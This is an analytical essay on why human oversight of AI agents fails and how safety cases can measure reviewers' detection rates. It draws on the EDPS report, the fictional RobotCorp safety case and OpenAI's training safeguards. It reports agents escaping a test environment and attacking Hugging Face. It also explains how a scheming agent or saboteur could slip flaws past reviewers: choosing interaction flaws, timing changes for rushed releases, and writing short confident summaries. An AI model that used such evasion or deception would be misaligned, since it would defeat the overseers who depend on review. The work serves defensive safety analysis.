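Putting a person in charge of an automated system often achieves less than organisations expect, even when nobody is hiding anything. In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, listed twelve mistaken assumptions about such arrangements in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making*. The table summarises them, with the report's examples.

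| Mistaken assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| The system will face only the conditions its designers expected. | In 2016, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash killed the driver. |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person. | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed serious conditions such as heart attacks. |
| Automation does not influence human judgement. | Radiologists read mammograms less accurately when an AI tool made a wrong suggestion. |
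| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it. | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed an algorithm's recommendation on suspects, although the decision was theirs. |
| The person has the authority to decide. | The UK exams regulator set up an advisory group but gave it no power to change how it applied its grading algorithm. |
| People and machines work better together. | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override a system that pushed the aircraft's nose down, and two aircraft crashed. |
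| The person has a workable way to override the system. | Polish job-centre advisers could change an algorithm's classifications, but some managers discouraged or forbade it. |
| Explanations improve oversight. | Clinicians chose antidepressant treatments less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. |
| Oversight makes up for a system's shortcomings. | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe treatments, and many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge it. |
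| The person knows what to do. | Basque judges and police often lacked the training to interpret a tool that predicts severe partner violence. |
| The person is able to do it. | The safety driver of an Uber self-driving car was watching a television show when the car killed a pedestrian. |
| The person intends to reduce the risk. | Australian officials with targets to meet issued automated welfare debt notices without proper review. |

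The EDPS chose these examples to show how oversight fails, so they don't show how often it fails. They are mostly about flawed systems and poor working conditions, and none tests whether people can spot a disguised act. Still, most of the problems would also help someone who wants to hide something. The finding about explanations is especially worrying, because a person or AI system that wants a harmful change approved can write the explanation that comes with it.

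Assuming that oversight makes up for a system's shortcomings can also affect which systems people use. EDPS argues that organisations treat the human reviewer as a safety net that justifies deploying a defective system. They may then test the system less thoroughly because they expect the reviewer to catch any problems. When the reviewer misses one, the organisation also has a convenient person to blame.

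Suppose a company will accept an AI agent only if it causes serious damage in no more than one job in 1,000. Without review, the agent it is considering would cause such damage in ten jobs in 1,000. The company assumes reviewers will catch 90% of these cases, so it approves the agent. If the reviewers actually catch 30%, the agent will cause serious damage in seven jobs in 1,000. The reviewers have made the agent safer, but the company is worse off than if it had not counted on them, because it would then have rejected the agent.

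Legal requirements for oversight could have the same effect if they let an organisation treat a reviewer's presence as proof of safety. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that governance frameworks specify what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether they realistically can, and cites Ben Green's 2022 critique of oversight policies in support.

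The obvious reply is that imperfect oversight is usually better than none. A reviewer who catches 30% of serious damage is worth having as long as nobody assumes the figure is 90%. The EDPS seems to agree. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls oversight an important safeguard but no "silver bullet". It recommends that organisations measure how many errors their overseers detect, and that they not use a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. This answers the objection for organisations that follow the advice, but not for a safety case without such measurements.

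### How overseeing AI agents can make people worse at it

Even a reviewer who starts out with the right skills may lose them. Mitchell and colleagues, at the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets. The operator is therefore least prepared in the rare cases when they have to take over.

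AI agents repeatedly ask for permission to continue, and people who approve request after request stop paying close attention. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. An engineer who wrote the customer export herself would probably remember why it checks permissions. After a year of approving an agent's changes to it, she might forget, and a new colleague who had only approved changes might never have known.

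Developers may then unintentionally train AI systems to take advantage of this. Suppose one version of an agent explains at length that its change might affect who can see customer records, and the engineer delays approval because she has questions. Another version submits the same change with a short, confident summary, and she approves it at once. If the developer uses approvals as a sign of good work, training will favour the second version, even if nobody wants a less honest agent. Mitchell and colleagues warn that models could similarly learn which failures their users are likely to detect.

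Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for the loss of skill is suggestive but limited. It includes developers' accounts of how tedious the work is, research on older forms of automation, and an early finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing essays is very different from reviewing code, and reduced brain connectivity does not show that anyone would catch less sabotage. The feedback loop is also a prediction, which they describe as potential.

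They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and the user has to keep up with its plan while it is running. They also doubt that people will have enough time to adapt, because agents are improving so quickly. This second reply is weaker, because nobody yet knows how fast people adapt to overseeing agents.

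Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, will solve the problem. But they point out that reviewers need attention and expertise to use these tools, and long use of agents may wear down both. They don't conclude that oversight is hopeless, and some of the measures they propose, such as regular practice without AI and planting known errors in an agent's work, would slow the decline or at least reveal it.

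If they are right, a reviewer's detection rate could fall while her job title, her tools and the number of changes she approves stay the same. A company that tested its reviewers before they began working with agents would have to test them again a year later.

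## The case for counting only detection that has been tested

A company that doesn't know how good its reviewers are can test them. The third view of human oversight is that safety analysts may credit reviewers with no more than the detection rate they achieved in a test against a stated adversary. If reviewers caught 70 out of 100 disguised harmful changes, analysts should assume they will miss 30% of such changes. Analysts should assume that untested reviewers will miss everything.

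The assumption that untested reviewers miss everything is a rule for assessing risk, not a prediction. Real reviewers probably catch some problems, because even a hurried engineer sometimes spots a missing permission check. The company keeps its reviewers and benefits from whatever they catch, but it can't use unmeasured catches to justify a riskier system.

Barrett and colleagues worked out what this approach would require in their August 2026 safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots.

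### How RobotCorp divides up its risk

The safety case aims to show that three months of work by the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm, defined as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. Harm counts over the whole life of the robots, so a flaw that the agent writes in its first week would still count if it killed somebody six years later.

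Barrett and colleagues divide the 1 in 10,000 among three sources of harm.

| Source of harm | Permitted chance over three months | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | A separate safety case on misuse would have to supply it. |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | The draft develops it in detail for the robots' code, without evidence for the new controls. |
| Mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Another separate safety case would have to supply it. |

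The shares add up to 1 in 10,000 as long as every possible harm belongs to exactly one row. A harm with several causes goes in the row of its dominant cause, but Barrett et al. had not yet tried this rule on mixed cases. Suppose a colleague hints that he would like easier access to customer records, and the agent deletes a permission check he never mentioned. The teams working on misuse and scheming could each reasonably assign this case to the other, and then neither would account for it.

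Human malice gets half of the total allowance, but the draft contains no argument about it. Barrett and colleagues considered this reasonable for a research exercise but acknowledged that at a real company it might mean the safety team had focused on the wrong risks. The scheming share has to cover both harm through the robots' code and harm the agent does directly to RobotCorp's own systems, such as its finances. The draft assigns the full 1 in 40,000 to the code, which leaves nothing for the direct harm.

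They also didn't derive the 1 in 10,000 from anything, and they list this among the draft's open defeaters. RobotCorp's figures therefore illustrate how a risk budget works, but they're no guide to how much risk a real robot maker should accept.

### A claim that a test could contradict

Barrett and colleagues withdrew Google DeepMind's assumption that oversight works as well on AI systems as on employees, because no measurement could contradict it. Suppose RobotCorp planted 100 harmful changes in the agent's work and its reviewers caught 60. That result would not contradict the assumption, because nobody had said how many they should catch. Even if the reviewers also caught 60 out of 100 harmful changes by employees, this would only show that oversight worked equally well on both, and it could still work badly on both.

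The replacement claim is that RobotCorp's checks will catch at least a fraction E of a described adversary's harmful changes before they enter the product's code. The claim also sets a limit on false alarms, because a reviewer could otherwise catch every harmful change by rejecting everything.

The claim assumes an adversary that writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, has read all of the company's code, and knows exactly how the review process works. The adversary can spread its attempt over many changes, but it can't alter the systems that run the checks or the records that link each change to an approved request. This standard is demanding, but it makes the claim harder to defeat, because the claim already allows for the objection that an agent might write better code than its reviewers.

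To guard against this adversary, RobotCorp would check every change with automated tools and use other tools to examine the agent's work over time. Two people would review any change that affects safety. Neither could be the engineer who gave the agent the task, so the colleague who wants the customer records could not approve his own request. The reviewers would judge the change before they saw the agent's explanation. If the company confirmed that the agent was scheming, it would suspend the agent and withdraw its recent work.

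E covers all the pre-release checks together, so it isn't the human reviewers' detection rate. This matters if the company wants to credit people and tools separately. Suppose the tools miss 10% of harmful changes and the reviewers miss 20%. If their misses are unrelated, only 2% get past both. But if the reviewers miss every change that the tools miss, 10% get past both, and the reviewers have added nothing. Barrett and colleagues therefore make the claim conditional on the safeguards not failing for the same reasons, and they list this condition as an open defeater too.

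The draft still marks the evidence for all the new code checks as "to be gathered". One planned trial would compare reviewers who see the agent's explanation with reviewers who don't, and record whether either group catches fewer faults as the changes accumulate. The draft lists 18 defeaters and resolves one. Barrett and colleagues recognised that a safety case in this condition could not support deployment, so they repurposed it to help RobotCorp's head of product development decide whether to keep paying for the controls and tests.

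### What a seeded test can prove

In a seeded test, testers place known harmful examples among ordinary work and count how many the reviewers catch. Because the testers know which examples are harmful, they can also count the misses, which ordinary records leave out.

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If reviewers miss a share m of harmful items, and the items are independent, the chance that they catch all n of them is:

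(1 − m)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the highest miss rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect score. Setting the chance of a perfect score on n items to 5% and solving for the miss rate m gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 60 items, the bound is about 5%. Reviewers who missed 5% of harmful changes would still have about a 4.6% chance of catching all 60, so a perfect score makes a higher miss rate hard to believe but doesn't exclude it.

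The number of items rises quickly as the target gets stricter. Suppose RobotCorp's agent submits 1,000 changes a week and the company replaces 20 of them with seeded ones.

| Seeded items, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Time to run the test |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 3 weeks |
| 300 | 1% | 15 weeks |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 60 weeks |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 weeks |

In the earlier illustration, RobotCorp's code checks needed a 95% detection rate when the robots also had physical limits, and a three-week test could support that rate. Without those limits, the checks needed a 99.75% rate, which would take 60 weeks to test, while the safety case covers only three months. To finish in three months, RobotCorp would have to seed about one change in 11, and its reviewers would then be working in conditions very unlike their normal ones. Adding a second safeguard would probably be easier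 than proving that the reviewers are nearly perfect, but RobotCorp would have to test that safeguard as well.

These figures assume no misses. With one miss, the company needs 93 items rather than about 60 to support a 5% miss rate, and with two it needs 124. It must also decide the size of the test in advance, because the bound is not valid if the company keeps adding items until the result looks good enough.

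The items must also be independent. If a tester makes five slightly different versions of each of 12 harmful changes, a reviewer who recognises one version will probably recognise the other four, so the 60 items provide little more evidence than 12 would. Catching all 60 would then support only the claim that the miss rate is no more than about 22%. Similarly, testing one alert engineer on all 60 items on a quiet Tuesday gives weak evidence of how her colleagues would perform, or how she would perform on a Friday evening.

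Finally, the result covers only the kinds of harm in the test. If all 60 items are missing permission checks, a perfect score is no evidence that reviewers would notice a robot arm moving slightly too fast. To support a 5% miss rate for each of six kinds of harm, RobotCorp would need about 60 items of each, or 360 in total. A test with ten of each would support only an average miss rate across the six, which could hide one kind that reviewers often miss.

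### What OpenAI asks for before training continues

Developers of the most capable AI systems have started to write safety cases for their own work. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

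The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that cover technical safeguards, the way the company runs its training, and how it investigates incidents. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, and should block a run if the model recognises too often that it is being tested. They should keep records that nobody can alter, attack their own containment systems to find the gaps, and monitor the model live with "high recall", meaning a high detection rate. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they do not cover what happens once employees or customers use the model.

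Under this OpenAI plan, software does most of the detecting, while people mostly make decisions and respond to alarms. Nobody is assigned to watch the model continuously. Staff review training data by hand alongside automated checks. An on-call employee receives urgent alerts, while the system is supposed to pause the run automatically. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists further roles from the proposal. Staff write dissents that imagine the run has gone wrong and explain why, and the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist approve the run.

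This division of labour fits the third view fairly well, because it doesn't assume that a person will notice a disguised act unaided. But it does require evidence that the monitors work. A claim of "high recall" can be tested only when somebody specifies a figure and an adversary, as RobotCorp's E is meant to do.

OpenAI did test its new monitors on one real case. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company replayed the record of its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and OpenAI already knew what had happened when it expanded the monitoring. Even if the company had chosen the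 case at random, one success would rule out only miss rates above 95%.

A test of detection also doesn't show whether the response to an alert works. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands*, a person at OpenAI acknowledged an alert within three minutes on 20 September, but the automatic stop failed and the training run continued for another two and a half hours. RobotCorp's plan includes a test for this kind of failure, in which the company would trigger a real alarm, time how long it takes to suspend the agent, and check whether it had withdrawn all the work it should have.

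By November, OpenAI had begun using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves to each new stage, and several layers of protection so that the company depends less on any single one. US agencies have also moved in this direction. In October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test very capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advise companies to test their controls and monitors by having people and AI systems attack them, and to confirm that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent after an incident. A company could follow this advice without calculating a detection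 rate, but it would at least discover some of the ways its controls fail.

thezvi welcomes OpenAI's proposal but doubts that carrying out every item would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He would also like the company to count an attempt as an incident even if somebody prevents it or the model abandons it. A record of prevented attempts would help with measurement too, but it would still omit the attempts that nobody noticed, so a company would need seeded tests as well.

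### Objections to relying on seeded tests

Seeded examples may be easier to catch than real ones, because whoever invents them can include only the kinds of sabotage they have thought of. This is a particular problem for RobotCorp, whose adversary writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer. If that reviewer writes the test, it covers only the lowest level of adversary skill that the claim is supposed to cover.

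A company can make the test harder by hiring outside specialists, or by telling the testers what the checks caught and letting them try again. Barrett and colleagues plan repeated attempts of this kind against RobotCorp's automated tools. A capable AI system could also help write examples, provided it isn't the agent under test. Barrett and colleagues insist that RobotCorp give no weight to anything the agent wrote, including its own software tests, until someone has independently confirmed it.

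Another way to look for misses is to recheck real work. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI automatically screens its agents' activity, then sends a random 5% of what passes for further review. If the review of a 5% sample found three harmful cases, about 60 would probably have passed the initial screening. Because these cases come from real activity, they can't be unrealistically easy in the way invented ones can. But the method finds only what the second check recognises, and at OpenAI the second check is an AI model. The estimate would miss any disguise that fooled both checks. Random rechecks and seeded tests make up for some of each other's weaknesses, though neither can reveal a kind of harm that no tester has imagined and no checker recognises.

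Reviewers may also behave differently if they know about the test. An engineer who expects sabotage this week will probably read more carefully than usual. If the tests continue for months, she might assume that anything suspicious is another planted example. The usual solution is to mix the examples into ordinary work without identifying them, as airport security does with fake images of weapons in X-rayed bags. If reviewers missed a planted change, RobotCorp would have to remove it before it reached a robot.

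Hiding the planted examples solves only part of the problem. If one change in 50 is planted, reviewers see harmful changes far more often than they otherwise would, and may lower their threshold for raising an alarm. The company could keep planting them permanently, so that test conditions become normal conditions, but it would then have to pay for the extra reviews and false alarms indefinitely. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that safety cases report measurements taken over a long period and in realistic working conditions, because a system can pass a one-off test and still become unsafe over time. They also warn that reviewers may lack the time, evidence or authority to do the job. A test without the usual deadlines and distractions would hide these problems.

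The most serious objection is that the test result goes out of date when the AI system becomes more capable. RobotCorp answers by limiting the claim to a particular version of the model, the software around it and its permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may propose code but not add it to the product until the checks have passed again. Barrett and colleagues point out that two safety standards, ISO 26262 for road vehicles and UL 4600 for autonomous products, impose the same kind of obligation when a manufacturer modifies a system.

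Retesting works only if the test reflects what the new model can do. Reviewers could catch all 60 of the old examples again even if the new agent had learned to write sabotage unlike anything in the test. Before retesting, RobotCorp would have to update its adversary, which requires knowing how capable the new model is. Barrett and colleagues therefore want AI developers to publish capability results in a form that customers can use to set their adversary models. They report that developers do not currently give customers the safety cases those customers would need to build their own.

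Frequent updates also make strict targets hard to meet. A company can't apply the old detection rate to a new model, because nobody has tested the reviewers against it. The company could repeat a 60-item test for every new model, but if one arrives every few months, it will never finish a 3,000-item test before the next. It can keep the old model for longer, limit what the new one may do, or accept a weaker claim about its reviewers and rely more on other safeguards.

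The managers who approve a safety case are also human reviewers, and a company could test them. Barrett and colleagues suggest planting an error in the safety case and asking the decision-maker to find it. They designed this test but did not run it.

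## Why a deliberate act changes the risk calculation

For decades, the nuclear industry has estimated how often human checkers miss honest mistakes. Its methods don't carry over to deliberate acts, because somebody who chooses what to do wrong can choose something the checker is likely to miss. A company therefore can't use them in place of testing its reviewers against sabotage.

### How reliability analysis counts human checking

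Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to make errors and how much those errors add to the risk of an accident. In the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) ask the analyst to estimate how likely each error is, how likely it is to go undetected or uncorrected, and what it would then cause. The 1980 text was a draft. Minogue dates the final report to August 1983 in *Research Information Letter No. 140*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission memo.

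Suppose a technician leaves a valve in the wrong position once in every 1,000 jobs, and the person checking the work misses one such error in ten. The valve then stays in the wrong position after one job in 10,000. In their handbook, Swain and Guttmann estimate how often checkers miss other people's errors, but warn that most of its error probabilities are extrapolations or their own best judgement. They call this "a regrettable state of affairs", because the industry had very little data on how people perform in nuclear plants.

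If two checkers would each miss 10% of errors alone, together they won't necessarily miss only one in 100. The second checker will tend to miss the same errors as the first if she assumes her colleague did the job properly, or if both work from the same wrong document. Swain and Guttmann describe five levels of this dependence, from zero to complete. The table applies formulas common in the field to these two checkers (p = 0.1).

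| Dependence | Chance that the second checker misses what the first missed | Result | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 23% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

*Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Kelly and Boring, 2009), includes a case in which a second person's check missed a mistake. In November 1991, a physicist picked up the wrong patient's chart and programmed a radiotherapy machine from it. He and a doctor then compared the machine's printout with the same chart, so the two matched. They found the mistake only after the treatment had started, when an observer asked how long it would last. The doctor said about a minute and a half, the physicist said more than 400 seconds, and the doctor went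 back to the chart.

Reliability analysts also adjust their estimates of human error for working conditions. In SPAR-H, one such method, an operator starts with a 1% chance of failing to diagnose a problem. Barely adequate time multiplies that by ten and high stress doubles it, so an operator under both has a 20% chance of failing. A highly complex problem multiplies the chance by another five. That would make failure certain, but SPAR-H applies a correction when there are three or more adverse conditions, which lowers the figure to about 50%.

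Swain and Guttmann's handbook covers people who intend to do the right thing and sometimes fail. It leaves out malevolent behaviour, which they define as "deliberate behavior calculated to produce a harmful effect". Kelly and Boring summarise a similar view from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, that "nobody comes to work to do a bad job". This is a good starting point for investigating accidents because it leads investigators to ask what made the mistake likely instead of whom to blame, but it excludes cases like the colleague who wants to sell the customer records.

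### When somebody chooses the flaw

Suppose the flaws that an AI agent introduces by accident come in three kinds, and a company knows how often its reviewers catch each.

| Kind of flaw | Share of accidental flaws | Detection rate | Missed, as a share of all accidental flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple coding slip | 60% | 90% | 6% |
| Faulty logic | 30% | 70% | 9% |
| Flaw that appears only when two systems interact | 10% | 20% | 8% |

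Reviewers miss 23% of the accidental flaws. If the company tested them on a realistic sample of past accidents, it would get this figure and could reasonably trust it for future accidents. But the figure is an average over the mix of flaws that accidents produce, and a saboteur doesn't have to follow that mix. A saboteur who always chose an interaction flaw would get past the same reviewers 80% of the time.

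Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to, because reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. A flaw the first reviewer misses is more likely than usual to be an interaction flaw, which the second reviewer will probably miss too. If the two judge independently within each kind of flaw, 9.7% of accidental flaws get past both of them, compared with 5.3% (23% of 23%) if their misses were completely unrelated.

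| Number of reviewers | Accidents missed if misses are unrelated | Accidents missed if reviewers share weak spots | Chosen interaction flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 80% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 9.7% | 64% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 51% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 3.4% | 33% |

Even the last column may be optimistic. If nobody at the company understands how the two systems interact, every reviewer misses the flaw for the same reason, and five reviewers are no better than one. The company would do better to bring in somebody who knows the other system.

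The best use of a training budget can also depend on whether a company is preparing for accidents or sabotage. Raising the detection rate for coding slips by ten percentage points prevents six misses in every 100 accidental flaws, whereas the same improvement for interaction flaws prevents only one. A company concerned about accidents should therefore train its reviewers on coding slips, but this would not help against a saboteur who uses interaction flaws. Training on interaction flaws would help against him, but only to a limited extent. If reviewers learned to catch 80% of them, he could switch to faulty logic, which they still miss 30% of the time.

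A saboteur can also influence the conditions that reliability analysts treat as facts about the workplace. The colleague could submit his change just before a release on a Friday evening and bury the deleted permission check in 2,000 lines of unrelated work. The SPAR-H multipliers were not designed for code review, but if they applied, rushing the engineer, putting her under stress and making the change complicated could raise her chance of missing the problem from 1% to about 50%, even if he did not disguise the deletion itself.

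The 80% figure assumes that the saboteur knows which flaws the reviewers miss and that one of those flaws serves his purpose. A new employee may not know what they miss, and if he picked one of the three kinds of flaw at random, he would succeed 40% of the time. If an interaction flaw wouldn't give the colleague access to the customer file, his best remaining choice is faulty logic, and his chance of success falls to 30%. An analyst who uses a figure below the worst case should have to say which of these limits applies and why. The saboteur's ignorance is a less secure limit than the system's design, because he can learn by watching which changes the reviewers reject.

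Deliberate acts differ from accidents in their frequency and consequences, as well as in how likely they are to be detected. Valve errors happen at a fairly stable rate while the job stays the same, but sabotage can suddenly become more frequent when an employee has a grievance or a buyer makes an offer. An accidental deletion could affect any file, and most files are unimportant, whereas a thief goes for the customer records.

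### Plans with several steps

A deliberate plan can also be easier to catch if it has several steps, because each one could expose it. The colleague's plan had five, from getting the agent to delete the permission check to finding a buyer. If overseers have only a 20% chance of catching him at each step, but one discovery is enough to stop him, the plan succeeds 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the time.

This works only if each step gives people a separate chance to notice, and if somebody acts on what they notice. If the same gap hides all five steps, for example because nobody monitors the billing system at weekends, the plan could succeed up to 80% of the time.

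The number of attempts matters just as much. If the engineer treats each failed attempt as a bug and the agent gets three independent tries at a plan that succeeds 33% of the time, it has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. The company can prevent this by treating an unexplained deletion as a possible attempt and reviewing the agent's other work before giving it another task.

### When the risk of being caught is enough

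Economists study deterrence with inspection games, in which one side decides whether to cheat and the other how much to check. Suppose an employee gains 1 if he cheats and gets away with it, and loses 9 if he is caught. If d is the detection rate, his expected gain from cheating is:

(1 − d) × 1 − d × 9 = 1 − 10d

In this example, the expected payoff of an attempt is negative when the chance of detection, d, is more than 10%. At the 20% detection rate for interaction flaws, the person would lose 1 on average per attempt, although he would get away with it four times out of five. Weak reviewers can therefore deter deliberate misuse even if they would miss most attempts.

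Cheating stops being worthwhile once the detection rate exceeds the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. If the records were worth 100 to the colleague and the penalty were still 9, reviewers would have to catch about 92% of attempts to deter him. For a given penalty, deterrence is therefore weakest when the gain is largest. It also depends on how likely he thinks he is to be caught. He may overestimate poor reviewers and be deterred, or go ahead because he thinks excellent reviewers never look. A penalty will do little to stop someone who doesn't care about it or doesn't expect to be around for it.

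How often a company reviews changes also depends on whether reviews save it money. Suppose a review costs $50, always catches cheating and then prevents a $5,000 loss. If nobody ever cheated, the company would save money by stopping reviews, but then employees would gain from cheating again. The two sides are in balance when the company reviews 10% of changes, so that employees no longer gain from cheating, and employees cheat on 1% of changes, so that a review prevents $50 of losses on average. If the company then doubled the penalty, it could cut reviews to about 5% of changes, but reviews would still break even at a 1% rate of cheating. Few companies calculate this precisely, but many cut back on checks that haven't caught anything for years.

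Whether deterrence also works on an AI system depends on what acts as the penalty. If an agent loses nothing when an engineer finds and fixes a deletion it made, the 9 in the formula becomes 0, and cheating is worthwhile at any detection rate below 100%. Suspending the agent and withdrawing its recent work, as RobotCorp plans to, would increase the penalty by setting back whatever aim the agent was pursuing. That might deter an agent that plans ahead, but one that removes permission checks because training taught it to, without weighing the consequences, would carry on. An agent that expects a newer model to replace it next month may also have little to lose.

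A company could test whether oversight deters an AI agent by varying the agent's chance of being caught and the consequences, and measuring whether it makes fewer attempts. Until somebody has done this for the agent in question, a safety case shouldn't count on deterrence. The company needs a seeded test to measure the detection rate in any case, but that test won't show how the agent responds to the risk of being caught.

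### Can anyone estimate how likely an attack is?

In the inspection game, how much people cheat depends on how much they are checked. Risk analysts who study terrorism have long disagreed about what this means for estimating the likelihood of an attack.

The practical argument for estimating the probability of sabotage is that a company has to divide its money between preventing sabotage, preventing accidents and everything else. If it refuses to state a probability, it just hides the one it is implicitly using. Experts can give a range, explain their reasons and revise the figure when they learn something new. They can also estimate how the probability would change as attackers respond to different defences.

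Critics argue that the attacker knows things the analyst doesn't, including whether he intends to attack, so a low estimate of the probability of an attack may reflect only the analyst's ignorance. The attacker can also react to what the defender does, and if he has read the risk assessment, he might choose a route because it was rated unlikely.

Treating the probability of each kind of attack as fixed can lead a company to make the wrong choice. Suppose analysts expect 90% of attempts to come through code changes and 10% through data exports, and the company catches 50% of each. It can afford to raise one detection rate to 90%, or both to 70%. The company spends everything on code changes because it expects to miss only 14% of attempts that way, compared with 30% if it splits the money. The attackers then switch to data exports and succeed 50% of the time. Splitting the money would have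 held them to 30% on either route.

Both sides have a point, and their disagreement matters less if the analyst separates how often reviewers catch a given type of attacker from how often such an attacker will try. A company can measure the first, but the second is mostly a judgement, and small changes in it have large effects. For example, RobotCorp's safeguards had to stop 99.75% of attempts if the agent had a 1 in 100 chance of making one. They would have to stop 99.975% if the chance were 1 in 10, but only 97.5% if it were 1 in 1,000. If a safety case gives only one of these figures, readers can't see how much it depends on a guess.

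Nuclear security avoids part of this problem by designing protection against a stated threat, often called a design basis threat. The authorities describe the attackers that a site must defeat, including their equipment and whether they have help from an insider. The operator must then show that its protection would work against them, but doesn't have to prove that an attack is likely. So a nuclear plant can use reliability analysis for workers who leave valves in the wrong position by mistake and a stated threat for people who do it on purpose. Barrett and colleagues take a similar approach when they specify what RobotCorp's adversary can do before setting a detection target.

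Somebody still has to decide how capable the stated attackers are. If the threat is too weak, the site can pass every test and still be vulnerable, and if it is extreme, no protection will be good enough or affordable. Choosing the threat therefore still requires judging what is likely. A company also can't use a stated threat to decide whether to spend its next million dollars on preventing sabotage or preventing accidents. Like a seeded test, a stated threat can go out of date when a new model arrives.

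### A safety case for people who adapt

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) combines a stated threat with estimated probabilities. It describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer can't argue that the assistant is incapable of helping, so it argues that its safeguards make the help take too much time and effort to obtain.

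People do very little of the detection in this design. The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, software screens its inputs and outputs, and users who keep making suspicious requests lose their accounts. A person gets involved when recorded incidents are serious enough to review and report to the authorities.

The developer pays a red team to get past these safeguards and measures how long each member takes to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, rather than assigning the safeguards a fixed detection rate. Members earn large sums for succeeding, and they should on average be more competent than the novices they stand in for and have at least the same resources. The developer keeps their accounts open during the main test so that bans don't interrupt it. A different red team estimates how long a banned user would need to get a new account, and the developer adds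 that time to the results.

Clymer and colleagues then convert these times into a level of risk. Experts estimate how many people will attempt the harm each year (a), how much damage a success would do (D) and how long people are willing to spend trying. If f(t) describes how that time varies between people and p(t) is the chance of success after time t, the risk is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates this with no AI assistant and again with the protected one. The difference is the "uplift", the risk that the assistant adds. Safeguards affect p(t), because people need longer to make the same progress. If a person without safeguards in the way makes Q useful requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, then:

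p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q)

For example, suppose that out of every 100 people who attempt the harm, 80 give up after three months and 20 after a year. With an unprotected assistant, each person's chance of success grows by one percentage point a month, so the expected number of successes is 4.8. If the safeguards triple the time each request takes, that number falls to 1.6. With no AI assistant, it might be 1.2. The safeguards would then have cut the uplift from 3.6 successes to 0.4.

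People outside the company will keep looking for weaknesses after release, and may share what they find. The developer in the example therefore keeps the red team working, lets its members search the internet and black markets for new methods, and corrects the deployment within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit. In the worst case, it restricts access to the assistant.

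Clymer and colleagues used a simulation to check whether a month is fast enough. They supposed that all the safeguards suddenly stopped working while novices were already partway through their attempts. With their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the limit. That leaves the developer enough time, but only because this kind of harm takes a novice a long time to carry out. The argument doesn't work for harms that need only a few requests or a few days, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem.

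The model depends on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say that some are false but that the developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

- Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
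- Safeguards don't change which requests people make, or in what order.
- People aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from making more.

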